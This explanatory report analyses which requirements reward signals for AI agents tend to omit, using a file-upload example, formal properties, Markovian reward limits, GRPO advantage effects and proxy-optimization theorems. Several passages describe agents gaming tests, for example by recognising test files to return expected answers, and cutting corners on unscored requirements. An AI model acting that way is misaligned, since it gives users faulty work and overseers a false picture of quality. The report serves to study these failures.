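# Which kinds of requirements reward signals systematically leave out

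## What rewards and requirements are, and how one falls short of the other

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the reward signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that behaviour that led to a high score becomes more likely. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running commands or clicking through web pages. The agent's environment consists of the tasks, tools and scoring rules, and an episode is one attempt, including its scoring. Training uses a great many episodes, and the score is the only information the algorithm receives about their quality.

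The people who want the work done usually care about more than what the score measures. A requirement is anything they need to be true of the result, or of how the agent reached it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that must move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, without the mug or anything else being broken. The formula the designer writes might penalise slowness or a wrong location and encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects, but leave out whether the mug breaks.

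Almost any reward leaves something out in this way. The omissions may follow no pattern, or rewards may repeatedly leave out certain kinds of requirement.

### Where rewards come from

The simplest source of reward is a formula that a designer writes by hand, using quantities a program can measure, such as distance or time. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. A fuller formula would also have required the red block to be the right way up and aligned with the blue one, and they note that such criteria are easy to miss.

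With software, a designer can often run the work instead of describing it. A verifier is a program, often a set of tests, that decides whether an attempt earns reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends compilers and tests as the main reward wherever the code can run. For outputs that cannot run, such as a written summary of a program, researchers tend to reward similarity to a reference answer. Verifiers commonly check only the end of the episode. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes rewarding the final decision and ignoring the reasons cited for it as the default in this style of training.

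Some qualities are easier to recognise than to define. For these, developers collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which outputs people prefer. Its prediction then serves as the reward. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of comparisons in which people watched two videos and picked the better flip.

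The remaining source is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a model judge scores one by one. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the coding benchmark FrontierCode. Its items include the quality of the agent's own tests, whether the changes stay within scope and whether they follow the project's conventions. Failing any blocking item sets the score to zero. A benchmark measures systems, but developers can also use its scoring rules as a reward in training. Rubrics this broad are still the exception. Of the eight benchmarks whose metrics the paper compares, five have a pass rate as their only main metric.

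### Kinds of requirement

A functional requirement concerns what output or effect a system produces for a given input. A non-functional requirement concerns how well the system does this. The usual checklist is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which divides software product quality into nine characteristics. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* lists them as functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. In the current edition, ISO/IEC (2023) added safety and renamed usability as interaction capability and portability as flexibility. Apart from functional suitability, the nine characteristics are roughly what engineers mean by "non-functional".

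Some requirements are harder to measure than others. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code but excluded compatibility and reliability, on the grounds that they can rarely be measured in tasks confined to one function or repository.

A rare-event guarantee is a requirement that something happen so rarely that ordinary sampling can't check it. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) quotes one from a railway specification, which sets a minimum average number of hours between failures of a dangerous type. A cross-cutting concern is a requirement that applies across many parts of a system and belongs to no single task, such as logging or access rights. Glinz explains in *On Non-Functional Requirements* that engineers nearly always organise a system around one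 dominant concern, typically a functional one, and that other concerns cut across that structure.

These classes overlap, and rewording a requirement can move it from one to another. Glinz gives the example of protecting customer data. "Prevent any unauthorised access" is non-functional. "The probability of unauthorised access shall be below 10⁻⁵" is also non-functional, but it is a rare-event guarantee as well. "Grant access only to users who have identified themselves by user name and password" is functional, though it still concerns security. Glinz therefore proposes classifying a requirement by the concern behind it, regardless of its wording.

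Eckhardt and colleagues classified 530 requirements from 11 industrial specifications, all of which the companies had labelled as non-functional or as some specific quality. They found that 75% described the behaviour of the system, and they argue that such requirements can often be treated the same way as functional ones. If so, a missing test for a non-functional requirement can't be explained just by the requirement being non-functional.

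### A file-upload feature and its six tests

Suppose that a coding agent works on a web application in which a small firm keeps its client records. The task is to let staff attach files to a client's record. The agent earns a reward of 1 if six tests pass and 0 otherwise. The tests do the following:

- upload a small PDF and expect success;
- download it again and compare it byte for byte with the original;
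- upload a 9 MB file and expect success;
- upload an 11 MB file and expect a refusal;
- look for the file's name and size on the client's page;
- attempt an upload without logging in and expect a refusal.

The firm needs at least ten things from this feature.

| Requirement | Class | Would a violation fail a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can attach a file and get it back unchanged | Functional | Yes |
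| The application refuses files over 10 MB | Functional | Yes |
| The client's page shows each file's name and size | Functional | Yes |
| A second file with the same name does not replace the first | Functional | No |
| A malicious file name cannot do damage | Non-functional (security) | No |
| Uploads stay fast when 200 people use the system at once | Non-functional (performance) | No |
| The documentation explains the new feature | Non-functional (maintainability) | No |
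| No file disappears when the disk is full | Rare-event guarantee | No |
| Uploads follow the project's access-rights convention | Cross-cutting | Only in part |
| Unrelated code stays as it was | Cross-cutting | No |

A file name can do damage because it may contain directions to another folder. In many systems two dots mean "one folder up", so code that doesn't check file names may overwrite the application's own settings when it receives a file named "../settings". A full disk is dangerous if the code reports success before the whole file is in storage, because the user then closes the window and loses the file. Neither situation arises in the six tests.

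The logged-out visitor test only partly covers access rights. Under the project's conventions, staff may open only their own clients' records, and every new feature must call the shared permission check. The test catches an agent that omits permission checks entirely, but not one that lets any employee attach files to any record.

A reward's coverage is the share of requirements whose violation would lower the reward. Coverage here is three out of ten, or four out of ten if the access-rights row counts.

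### Omission, misweighting and the wrong stand-in

An omission is a requirement whose violation leaves the reward unchanged. We can find one by breaking the requirement, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the reward changes. For example, code earns a reward of 1 whether it handles malicious file names well or badly.

Misweighting is a different fault: the requirement is in the reward but counts for too much or too little. *Anchor* (2026) gives a formula that shows how close the two can lie. It scores agents that work in business-management software on three quantities, each out of 100: c for checks that the business plan is feasible, o for how good the plan is, and h for "hygiene", meaning documentation and isolation. Leaving aside some violations that set the reward to zero outright, an agent that passes every feasibility check receives

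R = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h.

Completely neglecting hygiene then lowers the reward by 15 points out of 100. Whether that is too little depends on what the firm wants, but the reward does account for hygiene. In episodes where any feasibility check fails, however, the formula reduces to R = 0.25c, which leaves hygiene out.

A reward may also measure the wrong thing. For example, the test with the logged-out visitor checks whether a login is required, but the firm cares about who may open which record.

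In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards and distinguished three kinds of fault: misweighting, wrong ontology (using a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time) and wrong scope (measuring the right quantity over too small an area, such as highways only). Misweighting means the same thing in this report, and their ontology faults are mostly what this report calls the wrong stand-in. Omission falls under two of their categories. They class a reward that ignores political cost as an ontology fault, and a reward with too narrow a scope omits whatever happens outside it.

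Faulty rewards can lead to specification gaming or to cutting corners. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the scored objective in a way its designers would reject. In the upload example, an agent might write code that recognises the six test files and returns the expected answers. Cutting corners is broader, and means spending less effort on a requirement than the principal (the person or organisation the agent works for) would want. An agent that builds a working upload but never handles the full disk has cut a corner without gaming the specification.

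### Random or patterned

Measuring coverage separately for each class of requirement could show whether omissions are random or systematic. If they are random, every class should have the same coverage apart from chance, whereas systematic omissions should leave coverage higher for functional requirements and lower for non-functional ones, rare-event guarantees and cross-cutting concerns. This prediction has to be made before coverage is measured, because with this many classes some will look neglected by chance.

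In the upload example, the reward covers three of the four functional requirements and, if the access-rights row counts as uncovered, none of the other six. If the three covered requirements were drawn at random from the ten, all three would be functional in 4 of the 120 possible draws, or about 3% of the time. This figure is not evidence, because the example is invented. Even for a real task, it would overstate the evidence, because requirements that share one author and one specification are not independent observations. A serious calculation needs many tasks from many designers.

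Whether gaps are random or patterned also matters for training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined verifiers that consistently give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Unlike random noise, these errors can delay training, halt its progress or make it collapse, depending on their type.

A rival explanation is that designers reward whatever is easy to check, and class matters only because some classes are harder to check than others. This would produce much the same numbers. Glinz observes that a requirement stated in purely qualitative terms cannot be directly verified, while a quantitative one can be measured and an operational one can be tested. Requirements like the one about the malicious file name help to separate the two explanations, because a test for it takes only a few lines, hardly more than the test for the size limit. If such easy checks are missing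 about as often as hard ones, the difficulty of checking cannot fully explain the omissions.

A direct test needs a sample of rewards from all four sources. For each reward, someone must list all the requirements and sort them by class without looking at the reward. The test also needs a trial violation of every requirement on the list. No study published by December 2026 appears to have done all this. Berndt and colleagues suggest the ISO standard as a guide to what a coding benchmark should cover, but they did not audit the coverage of their nine benchmarks.

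Counting tests is not a reliable way to measure how well they cover requirements. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that roughly 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target non-functional requirements. In the specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues studied, 346 of 1,841 requirements (18.8%) were labeled non-functional. The gap is suggestive at best, because the figures come from different projects, the tests are ordinary project tests rather than rewards, and one requirement may take twenty tests while another takes one.

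Several recent audits supply parts of the design. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to break coding tasks into separate requirements and record which ones the official tests cover. Of 4,487 attempts that had passed those tests, 34.4% violated a requirement. They break this figure down by benchmark, not by class of requirement. They also build their lists of requirements from the task's text, so the count excludes needs that the text neither states nor implies. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) sorted the errors of four programs that check mathematical answers by category. The errors clustered heavily, and for one program, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of wrongful rejections. But Xin's categories are answer formats, and most of the errors are correct answers that receive no reward, whereas omitting a requirement lets faulty answers receive reward.

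The nearest thing to a direct test is an audit of AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a web browser. Developers use both to train agents. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions and spoiled them either by leaving requested work missing or wrong or by adding a change nobody had asked for, such as a duplicate payment request. The verifiers passed none of the 252 runs in which requested work was actually missing or wrong, but they passed 42 runs with a confirmed unrequested change. Those 42 runs broke the same kind of requirement as the last row of the upload table, where unrelated code should stay as it was. Abrich cautions that the audit does not estimate how common such gaps are, and that the difference between the two results partly reflects where the search took place, since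 whoever planted the errors had already read the verifiers' code. Planting errors from a checklist written beforehand, or from mistakes that agents make in ordinary use, would remove that doubt.

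## What a score from sampled episodes cannot register

Some kinds of requirements are harder to score than others because each reward comes from a finite episode and training uses a limited number of episodes. Computer scientists faced a similar problem when trying to prove programs correct, so they had worked out much of what finite observation can establish long before anyone trained coding agents.

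### Single runs, endless runs and pairs of runs

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as a program stopping with a wrong answer. Formally, every run that violates the property reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. One such run is enough to show that the program lacks the property, and an observer needs to watch the run only up to that point.

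A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. Formally, every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies the property. A finite beginning therefore cannot refute it, because the answer might still come later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines never stopping with a wrong answer and eventually stopping.

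In the file-upload example, "nobody without permission ever opens a client's file" is a safety property. A score can reflect a violation if it happens during the episode and the verifier checks the right place. "Every upload eventually finishes" is a liveness property, so no finite episode can refute it. This matters little in practice, because a designer can add a deadline. "Every upload finishes within 30 seconds" is a safety property that a test can check.

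A verifier may need to examine the whole episode to detect a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must not write to the network after reading from a file. This safety property concerns the order of events, so a verifier that inspects only the final state of the machine could miss a violation that a log of the episode would show.

Other requirements apply to the whole set of a system's runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Whether a run is acceptable then depends on what those other users observe in another run without the commands. Access control is also a security requirement, but it is an ordinary safety property, since each operation either matches the user's rights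 or doesn't.

Suppose an employee asks the upload application for "dismissal-letter.pdf" in a record the employee isn't allowed to access. If the file exists, the application replies "access denied". If it doesn't, the application replies "no such file". Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the difference between them lets the employee find out whether the letter exists. Detecting this leak requires comparing a run in which the file exists with one in which it doesn't.

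Two runs can be enough to refute a requirement. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety hyperproperty as one that k finite runs can always refute when it is false, and they show that checking it amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side. No finite set of runs can refute the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below one second, because further fast runs could always bring the mean down. A limit on the response time in each run would be an ordinary safety property, but it would be stricter than the original requirement.

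A verifier can run the finished software many times within one episode, so it can test a hyperproperty of the software (a requirement on how several runs relate to each other) without needing more episodes. But a requirement on the agent's own conduct, such as "the agent takes equal care over every client's records", may involve comparing one episode with another, and a score computed from one episode at a time can't reflect that comparison.

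Training can include such comparisons if it scores several runs together. In *HypRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) describe a firefighting agent and a medical agent on a small grid. The medical agent must not enter a burning zone until the other agent has put out the fire there. They write this requirement as a formula about a pair of paths and use a measure of how well the pair satisfies it as the reward. They use a version of the logic for finite runs because training samples are finite.

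### What a step-by-step reward can express

The form of the reward also imposes limits. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward Markovian, and scalar if it is a single number. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

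*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which tasks in three classes a scalar Markovian reward can express. It defines a task as a ranking of all policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions. Ranking only the best policy correctly would be much easier, and a suitable reward exists for any single deterministic policy. But training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

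**Multi-objective tasks** have several rewards and a rule for combining their expected totals. One rule maximises the lowest total. Another maximises one total provided that a second reaches a threshold. People often think about non-functional requirements this way, wanting as many features as possible as long as security is good enough. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can express a multi-objective task only if some weighted sum of the individual rewards ranks policies the same way. Neither rule meets this condition, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy reaches.

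Suppose an agent spends each step either hardening the code or adding a feature. We measure both totals as percentages of the maximum.

| Policy | Security | Features | Lower of the two | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always harden | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100w₁ |
| Always add features | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100w₂ |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50w₁ + 50w₂ |

The rule "maximise the lower total" ranks the coin-tosser first. But whatever the weights, the coin-tosser's weighted sum is the average of the other two policies' weighted sums, so it can't exceed both. No choice of weights therefore gives the right ranking, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem, no other scalar Markovian reward does either.

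**Risk-sensitive tasks** require caution about variable results. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected total, 5.5, but many people would prefer the safe option. To account for this preference, economists usually apply a function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The safe policy then scores about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66.

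No Markovian reward can reproduce this remedy in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable episodes in the same order, then one total equals the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. A square root does not have this form. Practitioners typically set γ to 0.9 or more, so the condition on γ is usually met. Exceptions exist in environments where many sequences of events are impossible, but a designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use them.

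**Modal tasks** depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In the upload example, the firm might require that an administrator can always restore yesterday's records, even if nobody ever needs to. For any one environment, the designer can write a suitable ordinary reward by listing the states from which return is possible and penalising all others. But if the requirement really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every environment. Skalse and Abate regard the listing as laborious and contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to handle environments that nobody has fully mapped.

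Consistency causes trouble too. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that no Markovian reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. The same difficulty affects cross-cutting concerns such as coding conventions. Suppose that a project has two files, that either of two date formats is fine, and that both files must use the same one. A reward that scores each file separately gives

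(A in both) + (B in both) = (A then B) + (B then A),

because the same four file scores appear on each side. The two consistent versions therefore can't both score higher than the two mixed ones.

Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all their settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

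### What changes when the score covers the whole episode

Rewards for coding agents are often less restricted than this. A verifier that runs after the agent finishes can compare the two files and reject mixed date formats. It can also take the square root of a total. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, one of which allows the score to be any function of the complete episode. Scoring this way removes the obstacles to risk aversion and consistency. It also permits non-linear rules within an episode, such as the one in *Anchor*, where a solution that fails any feasibility check loses all other credit.

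Some limits remain, because training still averages the scores over episodes. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of single episodes can express the aim of giving an outcome at least a certain probability while being indifferent to anything higher. If episodes with the outcome score higher, a higher probability is always better. For a rare-event guarantee, a designer can set a penalty for each failure but can't directly state "fewer than one in 100,000, and after that work on features". Whether the agent achieves that rate depends on the size of the penalty.

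The coin-tosser also cannot score higher than both of the others if the agent makes only one choice per episode. Each episode then consists entirely of hardening or entirely of features, so the coin-tosser's average score again lies between the other two.

Modal requirements concern what is possible, such as whether yesterday's records can be restored. The log of an episode shows only what happened, and nobody may have tried to restore them. A verifier can try afterwards in a copy of the system and score the result, but someone has to think of that test and build it for each environment.

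More expressive ways of stating an objective may also make training harder. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general, though they did not study this trade-off.

### Failures too rare to turn up

A requirement can be easy to express and still have no effect on training because nobody observes a violation. Suppose that an agent's work loses a file in one episode out of 10,000. If episodes are independent, the chance of at least one loss in n episodes is

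1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

With 1,000 episodes, the designers have about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one loss, so more than nine times out of ten they see a perfect record. They need about 30,000 episodes to raise that chance to 95%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every sampled episode is clean. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean episodes, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets Glinz's limit of 10⁻⁵ on unauthorised access would take about 300,000 clean attempts.

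Even that number holds only if the episodes resemble real use. If the disk in the training environment never fills up, code that loses files on a full disk will never do so in training, however many episodes are run. But a designer who thinks of full disks can simulate one and check the code in a single run. Sampling is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for failures whose causes are unanticipated or hard to reproduce.

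A reward can penalize a failure every time it occurs and still favor the behavior that causes it. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its episodes when its code waits for each file to be safely on disk before reporting success. Skipping the wait leaves more time for the rest of the task and would raise the pass rate to 80.1% if no files were lost, but one episode in 10,000 now loses a file. If the verifier catches every loss and scores the episode zero, and all of those episodes would otherwise have passed, the pass rate drops by only 0.01 percentage points, to 80.09%, which is still higher than the 80% the agent gets by waiting.

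More generally, let g be the gain in the pass rate, p the failure rate, and L the reward lost through each failure, where a pass is worth 1. The shortcut pays whenever

g > pL.

Here g is 0.001 and p is 0.0001, so L must be at least 10 to remove the incentive. A pass/fail reward can't take away more than the pass itself, so L is 1. If the firm would give up 10,000 successful tasks to avoid losing one client file, the reward counts the loss but gives it 10,000 times too little weight.

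A larger penalty, like those for crashes in some driving rewards, corrects the expected value but doesn't make the failures more frequent, so most batches of 1,000 episodes still contain none. The shortcut's benefit is also hard to detect in one batch, because the pass rate over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The incentive matters only because training can accumulate small advantages over many batches.

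### When every attempt has the same fault

Common violations can go unpunished too. A widespread method of training language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Each attempt receives an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

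If all rewards in the group are equal, every rᵢ − r̄ is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, under the usual convention that the advantage is zero when σ is zero. Some versions include a separate penalty to keep the model close to an earlier one, and only that penalty can still affect the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same effect for agents that call external tools.

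A requirement can fail to affect the advantages even when the rewards differ. Suppose that four attempts at the upload feature receive 1, 1, 0 and 0 from the tests, and that all four handle malicious file names badly. A designer who has noticed the problem subtracts 0.5 for it, so the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average also falls by 0.5, so the advantages are still 1, 1, −1 and −1. Violating the requirement lowers the score, but the model learns nothing about it from this group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) expresses the general point through the variance of a two-part reward, where a part that is constant within the group adds no variation.

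How often this happens depends on the violation rate. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p and groups of size G, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all rewards are the same as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

The formula also works for a single requirement if p is the rate of violation. With groups of eight attempts and a violation rate of 99%, about 92% of groups contain no attempt that meets the requirement. With a violation rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains a violation to compare with the other attempts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the learning signal from a pass/fail reward is strongest when half the attempts succeed. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because training automatically concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. It is a drawback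 for requirements that the model almost always or almost never violates.

Dividing by σ also undermines the large penalties discussed above. Suppose that seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth loses a file. Whether the eighth earns 0, −9 or −999, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, because σ grows in proportion to the penalty. This is the lowest advantage possible in a group of eight. Subtracting the average without dividing by σ would preserve the size of the penalty.

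*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several remedies for uniform groups. Some methods replace these groups with new samples, some predict which tasks will produce them and skip those tasks, and others derive a signal from the model's uncertainty about each word. Resampling can help if a few attempts meet the requirement. At a violation rate of 99%, it takes about 13 groups of eight on average to find one with both compliant and violating attempts. If the model never meets the requirement, resampling doesn't help, and the model's uncertainty carries no information about malicious file names. The group then needs a good example from elsewhere, such as a corrected attempt.

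Training that compares episodes within a group can still miss a hyperproperty. If a designer scores the group as a whole and gives every member the same score, subtracting the group's average removes that score entirely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves this. In one of its examples, each group has two attempts and the reward includes a bonus for variety, yet two different good answers and two copies of one good answer both produce zero advantage.

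### Three grades of difficulty

These obstacles differ in how hard they are to overcome.

| Grade | Requirements affected | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpressible in a score for one episode | Comparisons between episodes; limits on a probability or an average | Scoring many episodes together |
| Unobservable at this sample size | Rare-event guarantees; faults that all attempts in a group share | Provoking the failure on purpose; adding an attempt without the fault |
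| Too costly to check | Performance under heavy load; maintainability; cross-cutting concerns that require reading the whole system | Cheaper checks; checking a sample of episodes |

Requirements about what the agent could have done fall between the first and third grades. The episode's record alone may not show whether the agent met them, but a verifier can test afterwards what was possible, with some extra work.

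The third grade covers requirements that could be checked but would take too long to check in every episode. If training uses 100,000 episodes, a five-minute load test after each one would take 347 days of machine time, and a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each would need more than 18 years of full-time work. Checking one episode in 100 reduces that time a hundredfold, but 99 out of 100 violations then go unpunished, so the penalty must be 100 times larger to have the same expected effect. A method that divides by the standard deviation σ would cancel much of that increase.

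Functional requirements mostly fall outside all three grades. A test supplies an input, runs the program once and compares the output, and if the task is suitably difficult, some attempts will pass and others will fail. To that extent, the theory supports the prediction that coverage is higher for functional requirements than for rare-event guarantees and some cross-cutting concerns. It gives much less reason to expect low coverage of non-functional requirements in general, because many security rules are ordinary safety properties and a verifier can measure speed under light load in seconds.

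The tests in the upload example fully or partly missed seven requirements. Only two would take a lot of work to check, namely speed with 200 simultaneous users and documentation that really explains the feature. For the other five, a few lines of test code would catch the most obvious violations. The tests could upload two files with the same name, try the name "../settings", simulate a full disk, log in as an employee without rights to the record, and compare the files that changed with those the task should affect.

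## What optimization does to a requirement that earns nothing

A shortcut increases an agent's total reward when it gains more reward than its failures lose. Violating a requirement that the reward signal omits loses no reward, so any gain is enough. The harm then depends on how much reward the agent gains by neglecting the requirement and how strongly training optimizes for that gain.

### The minimum theorem

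Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the extreme case, in which the agent collects all the available reward. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, each scored so that more is better. For a piece of software, these might be speed, security and documentation. The attributes compete for resources because increasing any of them raises a continuous cost function, and only states within the cost limit are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

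The agent receives a proxy, an objective that increases with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. The agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the resource limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

Suppose the proxy includes speed but not security. Every attribute uses resources, so whenever security is above its floor, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to gain a little speed. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score. The agent's final state must therefore have security at its floor.

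Optimization drives an unmentioned attribute such as security to its floor even if the person values it a thousand times more than speed.

Being at the floor need not be a disaster, but a second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. Optimizing the proxy then brings true value below any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

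Their example is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. When the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first and then falls steeply. How far it falls depends on how low each attribute can go. If none can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, those two each end at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. Optimizing this proxy therefore lowers the total for a system that started at 17 but raises it for one that started at 10.

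Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem doesn't explain ordinary cases of proxies doing harm, because it shows only that optimization would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. Neth also notes that the theorem's condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can obviously do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Sometimes the proxy and the true value reach their maximum at the same point. If x and y share a budget of 5 and the true value is x + 2y, an agent that maximizes y alone reduces x to its floor, which is what the person should want.

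In software, the worst case differs a great deal between requirements. Having no documentation is a nuisance, but a program that handles a full disk badly may lose every file that clients upload that day.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent must hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, because a gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true value. They acknowledge that this is difficult when nobody has listed the attributes. Checking that unrelated code hasn't changed partly applies this idea, and it protects many qualities of the existing code without naming them. It doesn't protect qualities of new code, since a new upload feature, for example, has no earlier file-name handling to preserve.

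### Effort moves to what earns

Economists described a milder form of the problem thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some better than others. They cite a dispute about paying teachers by test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills tested. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality, or take poor care of shared machines.

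In their model, the worker's wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on noisy measurements. If the personal cost of working depends only on total effort, a larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Rewarding a task therefore makes less sense as competing tasks become harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage even when output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Employers can also restrict competing activities, or put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another.

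Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. An agent divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among N qualities of its work, and the reward covers K of them. The person gives quality i a true weight wᵢ, and the reward gives it a weight rᵢ if it covers that quality at all. The agent behaves as if quality i had the effective weight

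vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the reward covers it,
vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the reward, as opposed to the person's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. They then define a distortion index,

Dᵢ = vᵢ / wᵢ.

Every uncovered quality has D = 1 − λ, the lowest value. Wang and Huang prove that when effort has diminishing returns, an uncovered quality never receives more effort than the person would want, and receives less if every quality gets some effort.

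Suppose there are three qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. All true weights are 1, the reward gives the first two qualities weights of 1 and omits the third, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 1, 1 and 0.2. Because of the square roots, the agent does best by spending effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, or 1:1:0.04.

| | Budget | Effort | Qualities | Total value |
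|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the person | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| What the agent does | 3 | 1.47, 1.47, 0.06 | 1.21, 1.21, 0.24 | 2.67 |
| Best for the person | 51 | 17, 17, 17 | 4.12, 4.12, 4.12 | 12.37 |
| What the agent does | 51 | 25, 25, 1 | 5, 5, 1 | 11 |

With a budget of 3, the third quality is 76% lower than it should be, but total value is only 11% lower, because the other two have improved. Someone who judges the work by its overall value could easily miss that the third quality has been neglected.

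With 17 times the budget, the third quality returns to 1, the level the person would have chosen with the small budget. It still gets only about 2% of the effort and is 76% below the level the person would choose with the larger budget. A more capable agent can therefore neglect a requirement as much as its predecessor did and yet satisfy it better, so comparisons of successive agents depend on whether a study measures the level of a quality or its share of the effort.

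The minimum theorem rules out such a recovery because it covers the case λ = 1, where the agent cares only about the reward and the third quality gets no effort, whatever the budget. At λ = 0.8 the agent still has some concern for the person's aims, and the effect of that concern grows with the budget. But if training raises λ from 0.8 to 0.95 while the budget grows from 3 to 51, the third quality again receives only 0.06 units of effort. Whether extra capability helps an omitted requirement therefore depends on how much of the earlier concern survives the training that produced the capability.

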